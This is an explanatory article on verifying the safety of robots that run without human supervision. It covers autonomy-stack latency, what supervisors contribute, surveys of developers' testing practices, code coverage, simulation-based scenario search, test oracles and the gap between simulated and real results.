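# Safety verification of robots that run without human supervision

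## What a robot autonomy stack is and what a human supervisor does for its safety

Safety verification means checking that a machine meets its stated safety requirements. For a robot that moves and acts on its own, the checks have to cover the hardware and the software that turns sensor data into movement. They can often also rely on a person nearby who would notice danger and press the stop button.

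A robot runs unattended when no one is watching who could notice a fault and step in in time. Robots that could work this way are already on sale. MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* (2026) reports that the Swiss company ANYbotics has begun delivering a four-legged inspection robot for sites with explosive gases. It checks pumps, valves and pipes with thermal, visual, acoustic and gas sensors. Delivery robots, drones and driverless cars raise the same problem. Many have a remote operator, but the operator may be watching a different robot when something goes wrong.

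### From a laser reading to a motor command

The autonomy stack is the set of software layers between a robot's sensors and its motors. Perception detects what is around the robot, localisation determines the robot's position, planning computes a route, and control turns the route into motion. A messaging layer carries data between these layers.

In *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines*, Gao and Awuah-Offei (2026) timed each layer on a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it walked through a dark experimental mine. They traced every velocity command back to the laser scan behind it, so we can follow one reading through every layer.

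The reading starts in a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and sweeps its surroundings ten times a second. The sensor's driver program takes about 84 milliseconds (ms) to deliver a scan. An odometry program then takes about 8 ms to combine the scan with measurements of acceleration and rotation, estimate how far the robot has moved, and correct the distortion that the robot's motion caused in the scan. A terrain program takes about 41 ms to remove every point above a height of 1.5 m, including the mine's roof, and label each remaining point as ground or obstacle. The planner takes about 29 ms to draw outlines around the obstacles, link their corners into a graph of possible routes, and pick the shortest route. The controller then takes less than 1 ms to aim at a point half a metre ahead on that route and issue a velocity, which Spot's built-in locomotion software turns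 into leg movements.

The median time from scan to velocity command was 176 ms. The robot travels about 9 cm in that time at its top speed of 0.5 m/s.

Localisation runs alongside this chain in a separate program, which corrects the robot's position estimate by matching scans against a stored map. Each match usually takes at most 100 ms but occasionally takes 1.1 seconds, and the robot keeps walking on the last correction in the meantime. Gao and Awuah-Offei found that without these corrections the position error on the longer routes would have grown past a metre.

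Their timing stopped when the command was issued, so it left out the time the robot's body takes to respond. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes the delays outside the decision-making software on a physical robot, including reading out the image, transferring data, and the response of the joints. The controller therefore always acts on slightly outdated information, and a figure for a robot's reaction time is only useful if we know where the measurement started and stopped.

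The mine robot's software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source platform for building robot software from independent programs, called nodes. The nodes exchange messages, mostly by publishing them on named channels that any other node can read. Macenski, Foote and colleagues argue in *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) that this design makes components easier to reuse and test, but concede that it makes deterministic execution harder. Each node works at its own pace, so messages can arrive in a different order on two otherwise identical runs.

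### Modules or one learned model

An engineer can inspect the modules of a modular stack separately. If the mine robot walked into a pillar, its developers could replay the terrain program's output and see whether it had labelled the pillar as an obstacle. If it had, the fault lies in a later module. Nav2, the standard navigation package for ROS 2, is also divided into parts. On the small research vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026), one program computes a path in space and another turns the path into timed motion, and a tester can examine either alone.

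Vision-language-action models remove most of these boundaries between modules. Such a model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces low-level robot actions directly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a design with three parts. The first extracts features from the image, the second, usually a large language model, combines them with the instruction, and the third converts the result into control signals. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treats RT-2 as the turning point because it handled robot actions as tokens, the units of text that a language model predicts. These models are more flexible than modular systems, which usually manage only predefined tasks and need a lot of engineering for each new one. But the signals passing between their parts are long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so a person cannot read from them whether the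 robot has identified a pillar as an obstacle.

Some robots are halfway cases. Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 pavement delivery robots in the United States, has replaced its hand-written navigation rules with one learned model fed by LiDAR and cameras. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports company figures of a third fewer interventions by supervisors and speeds more than 50% higher in crowded places. Intervention counts measure how often a robot needed help, but a faster robot in a crowd could need less help while endangering people more often.

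### Requirements, operating domain and hazards

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that those requirements are the right ones for the real task and place, and *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, ties it to how the finished system behaves in its target environment. The mine trials successfully verified the requirement that the robot come within a metre of a target without human help. It did so in all 20 trials, over 717 m. But the planner cannot deal with moving obstacles, and the researchers had cleared the mine of people except for an observer at the goal. A working mine has people and vehicles in it, so a robot could meet this requirement every time and still be unfit for the job.

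The trials' findings apply within an operating domain, the stated conditions in which a robot is meant to work, such as the place, the weather, the speed and the people present. The Spot robot's domain is a mapped mine with nobody walking about. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires manufacturers of autonomous mobile machines to describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones in the instructions. Describing the domain completely is difficult. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. The challenges raised there included defining the domain and its boundaries completely, and the habit of giving a robot new tasks outside its original safety limits.

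Safety requirements come from a hazard analysis, which systematically lists the ways the robot could cause harm and what must be true to prevent each one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard analysis for a drone that inspects underground mines. The hazards included flying too close to a surface, hitting equipment or other objects and, at worst, starting a fire or an explosion. The engineers also planned for failures such as losing the radio signal, and required the drone to retrace its path and land safely by itself when one occurs.

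Any such list can miss hazards. Fisher and colleagues observe that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change during the machine's life, and they doubt that this holds for complex autonomous systems. A human supervisor's role includes dealing with hazards that nobody listed.

### What the supervisor contributes

PACT, a scale from aerospace, grades supervision from 0, where a person does the whole task, to 5, where the system does everything. At the level just below 5, the system acts unless a person objects, so safety depends on that person's attention. The Seoul delivery robots that Rojas describes cover 99.2% of their distance without human help, and one operator now supervises more than 20 of them, up from two or three at the start, which leaves less attention for each robot. An operator who divided an hour evenly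 among 20 robots would give each one three minutes. The remaining 0.8% of the distance is 8 m in every kilometre, about the width of a street, and interventions tend to cluster at crossings, construction zones and sudden obstacles.

A human supervisor can notice faults that no sensor reports. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should send 20 updates a second. Software can easily detect a drop to 10. It is harder to detect that the sensor has lost its calibration and is sending wrong data at the right rate, because the messages look normal. A person may see that the robot is walking too close to the wall.

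Human supervisors also judge unusual situations. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its fleet in November 2026 because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. One car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Human drivers usually understand what a police officer wants, even when it contradicts the road markings. In a smaller case, a Serve robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. The company said that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". By that account nothing had broken, but anyone watching would have known to stop the robot.

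Recovery, the supervisor's last contribution, gets less attention than stopping the robot. *The Marathon 2* (2020) describes Nav2's own routine for a robot that cannot proceed. The software clears the recorded obstacles from the map, spins the robot on the spot to look again, then waits for whatever is moving to go away. This helps when the obstacle was a sensor error or a passer-by, but does little for a wheel stuck against a kerb. Rojas notes that researchers who studied online videos of delivery robots counted seven pedestrians who pushed a stuck robot free, so people who don't work for any operator do some of the recovery work.

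### What survives a slow or broken link

A remote operator can do all of this only through a radio link. In a field test of remote driving over a 5G network, *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a mean delay of 193 ms for the video and 306 ms from the operator's command to the vehicle's motion, or 499 ms in total. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre in that time, and farther while the operator reacts. A faster network would remove only part of this delay, because an estimated 270 ms of the command delay came from the vehicle's controller and steering mechanism.

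When the link fails completely, the robot needs an onboard fallback. European law requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if a confirming signal fails to arrive within a set time. This is usually reasonable for a wheeled robot, but not for an aircraft in flight. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* warns that an aircraft without an onboard fallback could become an "uncontrolled missile". A robot could turn back instead, but guarantees for this are hard to obtain. Farrell and colleagues list autonomous backtracking after a lost connection among the open questions in a French Army robotics challenge.

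The table shows how the state of the communication link affects each of the supervisor's contributions to safety. Its last column gives the requirement the robot must meet itself when it has no supervisor.

| Supervisor's contribution | Over a slow link | With the link down | Requirement on the unattended robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing unreported faults | Possible for gradual faults, such as drift towards a wall | None | Compare sensors with one another and with the data they ought to produce |
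| Judging odd situations | Possible if the robot can wait for an answer | None | Detect that conditions have left the operating domain, and act cautiously |
| Stopping the robot | Too late for anything close by | Only an automatic stop on loss of signal | Detect people and obstacles, and brake without an order |
| Recovering the robot | Possible at low speed with usable video | Somebody has to go there | Get free unaided, or wait in a safe state where it blocks nobody |

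The third requirement is the easiest to write down and measure, and the second is the hardest because the robot must detect conditions its designers may never have described.

European law requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders. The supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. But where the law requires remote supervision, it also forbids the machine to run when that supervision is switched off. The supervisor need not watch continuously, so a robot can comply and still be unattended for most of the night. Engineers also seem to be in no hurry to remove the supervisor. Six of the 11 case studies that Farrell and colleagues compare keep a human who oversees, coordinates or makes the final decision. One of the six is a nuclear inspection robot whose design already has a physically separate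 safety system.

A hypothetical wheeled robot inspects an industrial plant at night, alone and without a human supervisor. Its top speed is 1.5 m/s, and it brakes at 2 m/s². It starts to brake 0.4 seconds after its sensors detect something. A cleaner may walk in while it is working.

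## What developers say they check

A robot that runs unattended has to detect its own faults, recognise unusual situations, stop in time and free itself when stuck, all of which a supervisor would otherwise handle. Several research groups have asked developers what they test. Most of the surveys about robots date from 2019 or 2020, when learned models were still rare in autonomous systems, so they are partly out of date. The interviews from 2026 are mostly about driverless cars.

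### Field tests before simulation

Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from 11 companies and institutions for *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (2020). Two turned out to work on other kinds of software, so the findings come from the remaining ten, who described 12 testing practices. They ran the whole robot in a place like its future workplace (field testing), replayed logged sensor data, tested in simulation, followed written test plans and checked compliance with standards. They also tested single functions (unit testing), performance, hardware, and robustness to problems such as a broken sensor. As the software changed, they reran old tests, rebuilt and tested the system automatically, and repaired the tests. None of the 12 practices is a security test. Afzal and colleagues sought variety and make no claim about how common each practice is.

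One engineer took the robot into the field once or twice a week, and two others described field trials of one or two weeks after every development cycle. All the interviewees knew the advantages of simulation, but few used it for testing, and only one mentioned using it for automated tests. The chief technology officer of a startup said simulation was the best way to test certain algorithms, but that the company tested in the real world instead.

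The interviewees also described nine challenges, which help explain this preference. Afzal and colleagues grouped them into real-world complexity, the community and its standards, and component integration. Before developers can simulate a robot, someone has to model its sensors, its surroundings and how its parts affect one another. A field trial already has all of these, but it needs working hardware and people to run it, so a team can hardly repeat it after every software change.

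Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2021) surveyed robot developers in November 2019 for *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* and found that 84% had used simulation for testing. The survey counted trying out early code by hand in a simulator as testing and the interviews did not, which may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. The sample may also have favoured simulation, since 151 people began the questionnaire but only 82 finished it, all of whom had used a simulator. Of those who tested in simulation, 61% had tried to automate it, which is about half of all respondents. The obstacles they named included the simulation gap (the difference between how a robot behaves in a simulator and in the world), results that did not repeat, and high resource requirements.

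For *Robotics Software Engineering*, García, Strüber and colleagues (2020) interviewed 18 practitioners from 15 companies and surveyed 156 people, about 6% of those they had invited. Of the survey respondents, 88% said they did real-world experiments always or very often, and 79% said the same of "testing and simulation", though the two categories overlap. By the same measure, the most common quality checks were integration tests (65%), which show whether components work together, code reviews (61%) and unit tests (56%). Performance tests were less common (36%).

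Formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and prove things about it, came last at 6%. That figure excludes the 43% of respondents who answered "don't know", so only about five of the 156 used formal methods regularly.

García and colleagues also found that 82% of respondents regularly reused source code, but only 28% regularly reused test cases. Components are often moved to new robots without their tests. To make components work together, 72% relied on their team's experience and 43% relied on clearly defined interfaces. A team that relies on experience may not discover a mismatch between two components until it runs them together.

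### Safety, security and reused components

For *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) surveyed 110 participants between April and June 2019. The space industry was the most common field, followed by aviation and the military. Only about a third of participants answered the questions on verification, which came near the end.

Of the 36 people who said which qualities they had checked, 83% had checked performance, 78% correctness and only 56% safety. Four people (11%) had checked security. Some respondents may have skipped safety checks because their systems could not hurt anyone, but this probably does not explain the whole shortfall, because 84% of respondents to an earlier question rated the consequences of a failure in their application as major or worse.

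Of 32 respondents, 56% had specifically verified the autonomous functions themselves, 22% had not, and 22% chose "not applicable". Without the last group, the share who had verified them is 72%, so the 56% figure makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it was.

Only 19% of 33 respondents had specifically verified reused components, and 56% had not. Yet most of those who reused software for their autonomous components had taken at least 30% of the code from elsewhere. A quarter of respondents reported bugs caused by reuse, such as version conflicts, incompatibilities and old, unfixed bugs.

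A component can also work as intended and still be wrong for a new robot. The mine robot's terrain program has a 1.5 m height cut-off, so on a taller robot it would leave out obstacles at head height.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) gives some support for the low security figure. It describes surveys from 2019 to 2021, one of which received 52 responses from ROS users. Network assessments and security audits took place in only 26% of cases. Both samples are small and old. People with no interest in security also had little reason to answer a security survey, so the true share may have been lower.

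Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues also asked what happens when an autonomous component breaks a rule or makes an error. The most common response was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%). Autonomous action accounted for 16%. Respondents could choose several options, but the percentages add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of all answers rather than of respondents. If so, half of the answers depended on a person, who would be absent in unattended operation.

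The same caution applies to the figures for methods of checking autonomous components. Simulation received 20%, unit and integration testing 19%, and manual reviews 18%, but this does not mean that only one developer in five used simulation.

In 2019 only 12% of the autonomous components in this survey used machine learning. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out what has changed.

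### What practitioners say in 2025 and 2026

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine driverless-car companies in six countries. Nearly all of them tested in stages, first with software models of the vehicle, then with real hardware connected to a simulator, and finally with whole cars. Two interviewees wanted to move suitable tests into simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. They kept physical tests for problems such as hardware faults and communication delays.

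This differs from 2020, when developers tended to test in the field first. The reason may be company size rather than time, since a large carmaker can afford simulators that a robot startup cannot. Six of the nine companies have more than 10,000 employees, whereas more than half of the respondents to the 2019 simulation survey worked in organisations of 50 people or fewer.

The nine companies had no common rule for deciding when they had tested enough. Interviewees mentioned requirements, the range of scenarios tested, mileage targets, certification results and their own experience. Two said time and resources also limited testing. None knew an established way to tell when a set of test scenarios was complete. One, who used structured safety arguments, still found it hard to define "safe enough".

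They also had no general remedy for occasional failures that testers cannot reproduce. These failures are a particular problem for an unattended robot because nobody sees them happen, and the logs may be the only evidence. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts and did not inspect any company's test records.

Learned driving has made it more pressing to know how complete testing is. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 challenges named by 21 practitioners at one car company, who picked two as the most critical. These were how to test end-to-end driving systems, in which one learned model turns sensor data directly into driving actions, and how to determine how complete that testing is. The paper also reviews 17 studies on these two problems. Most of the studies generate dangerous scenarios, which gives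 testers more cases to run but does not show how many are still missing.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*. Respondents also wanted more varied rare situations, a smaller gap between simulation and reality, and more comprehensive test criteria. However, 59% of them worked at research institutes, and the researchers kept only responses they judged complete and of high quality. The survey is therefore a better guide to expert opinion than to ordinary practice in companies.

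There is much less recent testimony about robots other than cars. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) includes a feedback survey at ANYbotics. Eight engineers answered, and most rated themselves proficient or better in navigation and in testing. They know the machines well, but a sample of eight from one company cannot represent the industry.

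### What researchers study, and what code coverage measures

Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, collected 247 academic papers on robot testing and sorted them by the categories in international software testing standards. They counted 43 papers on simulation-based testing and 41 on field testing, but only seven on integration tests and three on unit tests. This emphasis on the whole robot makes faults harder to trace, because when a fault first appears in a test of the complete system, developers must work out whether one component caused it or several did together.

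They found only two papers on white-box testing, in which testers use the program's source code to design their tests. They found none on statement, branch, decision or data-flow testing, which are ways of designing tests to reach a given level of code coverage (how much of the program the tests exercise).

A simple braking rule shows how the measures differ. Suppose the night inspection robot's program first sets the speed to the planned value. If an obstacle is near, or if the laser scan is late while the robot is moving, the program changes the speed to zero. It then sends the speed to the motors. The table gives the fewest tests needed to satisfy each measure.

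| Coverage measure | What the tests must do | Fewest tests for this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Run every instruction at least once | 1 |
| Branch or decision | Make the whole "if" condition come out true once and false once | 2 |
| Data flow | Follow each value of the speed from where the program sets it to where the program sends it | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision | Show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself | 4 |
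| All combinations | Try every mix of true and false for the three conditions | 8 |

Suppose a robot is programmed to stop when an obstacle is near or a scan is late. One test with a near obstacle runs every instruction, so statement coverage reaches 100%. Adding a test with a clear path and an on-time scan completes branch coverage, but neither test includes a late scan. Modified condition/decision coverage requires a test in which no obstacle is near and the late scan alone makes the robot stop.

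Full coverage does not prove that the rule is right. A test also needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the robot behaved correctly. If the programmer had set the braking distance far too short, all eight combinations could still pass. Code coverage is also a poor guide to learned models. Almost any image runs most of a neural network's code, so testing one image can produce high coverage but little evidence of how the network will handle the next.

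The count of papers is an imperfect guide to what developers check. Pairs of researchers screened some of the papers, and before discussing their disagreements they agreed on only half of those they judged by title and 71% of those they judged by abstract. More importantly, routine unit tests rarely merit a research paper. One of the developers whom Afzal and colleagues interviewed in 2020 analysed code coverage for smaller software modules. The absence of papers therefore shows a lack of research, but developers may still be measuring coverage without publishing the results.

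### Comparing the answers with the code

Public code offers a partial check on what developers say. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 141 open-source ROS repositories containing robot controllers. It found signs of simulation in 78 repositories, unit tests in 18 and integration tests in seven. It found no evidence of testing in 51.

Even the figure for simulation is generous, because the researchers counted any repository with simulator files as having been tested in simulation. Only one repository had predefined scenarios for repeated runs: a circle, a figure of eight and a straight line. In most projects, developers seem to have started the simulator by hand and watched what the robot did. This supports the 2019 finding that developers often use simulation but seldom automate it.

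The unit tests mostly checked simple things, such as whether the program had loaded its settings or reacted to outdated input. None checked how a controller's output changed over time, which determines whether a robot settles on its path or swings from side to side. No repository had a code coverage report.

Unit tests were present in 13% of these repositories, although 56% of the respondents to García and colleagues' survey said they used them habitually. We can't use the difference to measure exaggeration, because the survey reached many people in companies, while the repositories are public and some may be student or research projects. Companies may also keep their tests private, and repositories seldom include records of field trials. Surveys and interviews remain the best source for such habits, and for obstacles such as a lack of time or equipment. But none of the surveys described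 here measured how many faults the respondents' tests caught.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software*, ran the developers' unit tests for Autoware, an open-source driving platform with more than 200,000 lines of code. In the eight modules that had any unit tests, 40 of the 103 packages had them. The tests executed 36% of the functions in those 40 packages, and only 16% in the planning module. The perception and sensing modules had no runnable unit tests, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their dependence on learned models and sensors.

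Autoware's unit tests were fairly thorough where they existed, running on average about 89% of the lines in each function with branches that they reached. But they never ran an important file that estimates the vehicle's position. In another localisation program, they missed a branch that reports an error when a message from the motion sensor arrives too late. Simulated drives may run some of this code, but Wang and colleagues did not measure that. An Autoware developer could truthfully tick "unit testing" in a survey even though no unit test had triggered that timeout error.

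## What tests in simulation and on real robots can show

Suppose a developer changes the night inspection robot's software so that the robot starts braking 2 m from an obstacle instead of 2.5 m, which lets it work in more cluttered areas. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.6 m during its 0.4-second reaction time and another 0.56 m while braking. The total of 1.16 m is less than 2 m, so the change looks safe. Before the robot returns to the plant, the developer can run several kinds of test on the new software, which differ in how much of the robot and its surroundings is real.

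### From a unit test to a field trial

A unit test would report an obstacle at 1.99 m to the braking function and check that it commands a stop, then report one at 2.01 m and check that it doesn't. Testers call this boundary value analysis, and Chur and colleagues found no robotics papers about it. The test doesn't cover the rest of the robot's behavior, including how long a laser scan takes to reach the function. Integration tests can expose mismatched message formats, or faults that depend on the order in which messages arrive.

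Such tests can also fail when the code is correct. In *ROBO-SWE*, Haratian, Ansari and colleagues (2026) collected 236 reported problems from public robotics projects, each with the developers' fix and tests. When they checked 14 problems at a time on 12 processor cores, the developers' fixes failed the tests for 15 ROS 2 problems, but 11 of those fixes passed when the machine was not busy. A robot's onboard computer also gets busy, and a test on an idle workstation does not show how the code will behave then.

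Replay feeds recorded sensor data through the new software. The recording contains real noise and reflections, so replay is a good way to check that perception still finds the obstacles it found before the update. But a recording cannot react to the robot's choices, so after the new software makes a different decision, the replay no longer shows what would have happened. For example, if the old software braked 2.5 m from an obstacle and the new software would brake later, the recorded scans from 2.5 m onward come from a robot that is slowing down, while the new software would still be driving at full speed.

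A simulator reacts to the robot by computing each new sensor reading from the robot's last command. In software-in-the-loop simulation, the robot's program runs on an ordinary computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces that computer with the robot's real electronics, which receive artificial sensor values and send motor commands back to the simulator. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can therefore reveal that the onboard computer is too slow or runs out of memory. Both tests simulate the floor and the brakes, so neither can show that the real robot slides on wet concrete.

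A field trial can show how a robot behaves on a wet floor only if the floor is wet that day. Such trials cover few situations, and nobody can safely send a person into the robot's path to see if it stops. In *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) distinguish offline field tests, which use a copy of the system at the real site, from online tests on the working system itself. Online tests are more realistic but bring risks to safety and privacy. The paper offers 20 guidelines, eight for developers who prepare ROS software for such tests and 12 for the teams that run them. Three concern how to write down the properties to check, whether in formal logic, in a purpose-built language or as scenarios. Caldas and colleagues validated the guidelines with two questionnaires, which drew 55 answers about their clarity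 and usefulness, but did not measure whether teams that follow them find more faults.

Unattended robots also need trials long enough to expose faults that develop slowly, such as a program gradually filling the memory. Chur and colleagues describe an obstacle detection and navigation system that was field-tested for several weeks. They found no robotics papers on testing memory management, and none on load testing, which raises the workload until performance breaks down.

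### Which faults a simulator can reproduce

Many robot developers have believed that the bugs that matter appear only on real machines. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, examined this belief using ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, planes and rovers. They selected 228 bug-fixing changes from its history and worked out what triggered each bug, mostly from the code and its description and sometimes by running the faulty version.

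Of the 228 bugs, only ten needed physical hardware, 13 needed several events at once, and 22 depended on surroundings such as wind. At least 183 (80%) therefore needed none of the three. One of these appeared after a few simple commands. If an operator armed the motors twice and then disarmed them, the drone could not be armed again. However, 81 bugs (36%) appeared only in particular configurations, so a team that always simulates the default settings could miss them.

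Timperley and colleagues studied only bugs that somebody had noticed and fixed. They acknowledge that simple bugs may be easier to report and repair, and that ArduPilot's control loop is simpler than those of many robots. Their study is good evidence that simulation catches errors in control logic early, but weak evidence about faults in perception.

### Searching for a dangerous scene

A simulator can reveal a failure only in a scene that has been built, and scenario search automates the building. To test the braking change, the tester might describe a scene in which a cleaner walks straight towards the robot, and have the search vary the cleaner's speed. The score is the smallest gap between the cleaner and the robot before the robot has stopped.

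With the cleaner standing still, the gap is 0.84 m. Raising the walking speed to 0.3 m/s shrinks the gap to 0.49 m, so the search keeps raising it. At 0.6 m/s the gap is 0.15 m, and at 0.8 m/s the robot touches the cleaner before stopping. The old rule would have left a gap of 0.42 m. The new braking distance was safe only if obstacles stood still, an unstated assumption in the developer's first calculation.

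Real searches vary many parameters at once. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* describes a search for ANYbotics' four-legged robot, ANYmal. The search started with a 10 m walk and five hand-made obstacle layouts, including boxes, cylinders and corridors. An evolutionary algorithm then moved, resized and rotated the obstacles, ran each new scene and favoured changes that brought the robot closer to an obstacle.

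The search generated 429 tests for one experimental navigation algorithm, which reached its goal safely in 40.3% of them. In 42.2%, a separate safety function stopped the robot because it was about to hit something. The algorithm sometimes approached gaps narrower than 1.5 m dangerously, and sometimes avoided one that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route.

A second algorithm succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests, with safety stops in 7.7%. This comparison was biased towards the second algorithm, because the search had targeted the first one's weaknesses. When the researchers generated 422 new tests against the second algorithm, its success rate fell to 68.3%, so most of its advantage was real. These percentages don't measure how often a robot fails at work, because the search was designed to find difficult scenes.

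ANYbotics then used the search for six months on five versions of its own navigation software, but keeps those results confidential. All eight engineers who answered the feedback survey rated it effective at finding unknown failures, and one reported that the search had already produced every failure they had seen. Field tests during the same period revealed two new types of failure, and the team had to build simulated tests for them afterwards. The generated scenes contained only stationary obstacles, so the search would not yet find the night robot's problem with a walking cleaner. Engineers asked for moving obstacles, irregular shapes and more realistic sensor noise.

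### Deciding whether the robot behaved correctly

The search needed only a distance to rank scenes. Choosing the test oracle, the rule for whether a run passes or fails, is harder. If a cleaner walks into a robot that has almost stopped, the robot fails under a rule against any contact but might pass under a rule against contact above a certain speed. The choice between these rules depends on what the safety requirement is meant to prevent, which simulation cannot determine.

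Some requirements translate directly into an oracle. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, use this rule for a drone:

G(battery low ∧ airborne → F[0, Δ] parachute deployed)

G means "at all times" and F[0, Δ] means "at some point within the next Δ seconds". The rule therefore requires a drone that is in the air with a low battery to deploy its parachute within Δ seconds. The example drone has a flaw that blocks the parachute above or below certain altitudes, and checking the rule reveals this flaw without anyone specifying the correct flight path. A drone that deployed its parachute on time over a motorway would still satisfy the rule.

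Most robot faults come without a simple rule for detecting them. Tuzikov (2026) notes in *RoboBugBench* that only 15 of the 156 runtime bugs in a catalogue of real ROS bugs came with a test that exercises them. A robot can also satisfy a simple rule without doing its job. For example, a robot that never moves passes every collision test, so a test suite must also check that the robot completes its task.

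Tuzikov built simulated driving tests for 33 faults in the Nav2 navigation software, then tried them on 11 fake repairs that each hid a fault's symptom without fixing the fault. The tests accepted all 11. One fault crashed the localisation program when someone set a certain value to zero. The fake repair accepted the new value but stored it where no other code would read it, so the program no longer crashed, but the new value had no effect on how the robot drove.

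A better statistical comparison of the same runs rejected four of the fake repairs and none of five genuine ones. A stricter version rejected seven fakes but also one genuine repair. The remaining fakes looked too much like correct repairs in the measurements the tests recorded. To catch them, a tester would have to record more of the program's internal state, because more runs or tighter limits could not recover the missing information.

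Researchers have tried to automate the judgement of whether a robot arm with learned software passed a test. *MANGO* (2026) generates checks, called oracles, that make this judgement. They agreed with hand-written checks in 91% of 2,814 runs. In some of the disagreements, the generated oracle was wrong. In others, the hand-written check covered only where the objects ended up and missed a step that the robot had done wrongly.

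Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, used two vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether simulated robot arms had completed their tasks in 1,032 videos. Gemini identified more of the successes, but GPT's reports of success were more often correct. GPT's results are preferable for a safety check, because a false report of success lets a fault through. The models' uncertainty scores did not predict their mistakes, so a tester could not use them to choose which videos a person should review. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

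### Measuring the simulation gap

Even a perfect oracle can evaluate only what happened in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the simulation gap as many gaps, one for each physical effect that a simulator models inaccurately. A simulator that is accurate enough for one test can therefore give misleading results in another.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) measured the gap between simulated and real results for a small rover that a neural network steers around a track using camera images. In simulation, the researchers altered pixels in the images to try to make the rover leave the track. They then repeated 60 of these tests on the real rover, 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not. Each of the 60 tests ran twice in simulation and once on the real rover, giving 120 comparisons.

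| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 95% of the comparisons where the simulated one failed, and in 47% of those where the simulated one passed. Simulation was therefore reliable for finding failures but very poor for ruling them out.

The 47% figure probably overstates the gap between simulation and reality. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns that left less room to recover from a steering error. The images were also deliberately disturbed, so the figure does not apply to ordinary driving. At ANYbotics, four of the eight engineers had no concern about the gap and the other four had only marginal concern. The gap may be smaller for navigation that relies on measured distances than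 for a network that steers from camera images, but the ANYbotics evidence is only the engineers' opinions, and one of them would still retest on a real robot.

Simulated and real results also differ for robot arms. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) compares the two for eight learned models on seven tasks. The simulator ranked four of the 28 pairs of models in the wrong order. The researchers suspected faulty contact physics, such as a simulated object behaving impossibly when the gripper touches it, but removing the affected runs did not change the order of any pair.

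### Simulators learned from video

Learned models make it harder to decide what to test. In *We know how to build smarter robots* (2026), Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, argues that lists of test cases work reasonably well for robots that imitate recorded demonstrations. Kolhar thinks the lists fail for robots that learn by trial and error, because their range of possible behaviour is too large.

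A learned world simulator can cover more situations because nobody has to model each object by hand. It is a video model that predicts future camera images from the current ones and the robot's next movements. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared such a simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. The trials tested eight versions of a policy, the learned program that turns images and instructions into movements. The simulator ranked the versions accurately and correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would harm performance more than a new background, but its predicted success rates were too low.

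Other learned simulators overestimate how well policies perform. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier, although the comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy. The error can also vary between policies, so a tester cannot correct the results by a fixed amount. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports that an existing video model underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, measured against a conventional simulator, while the paper's own model stayed within seven points for all eight.

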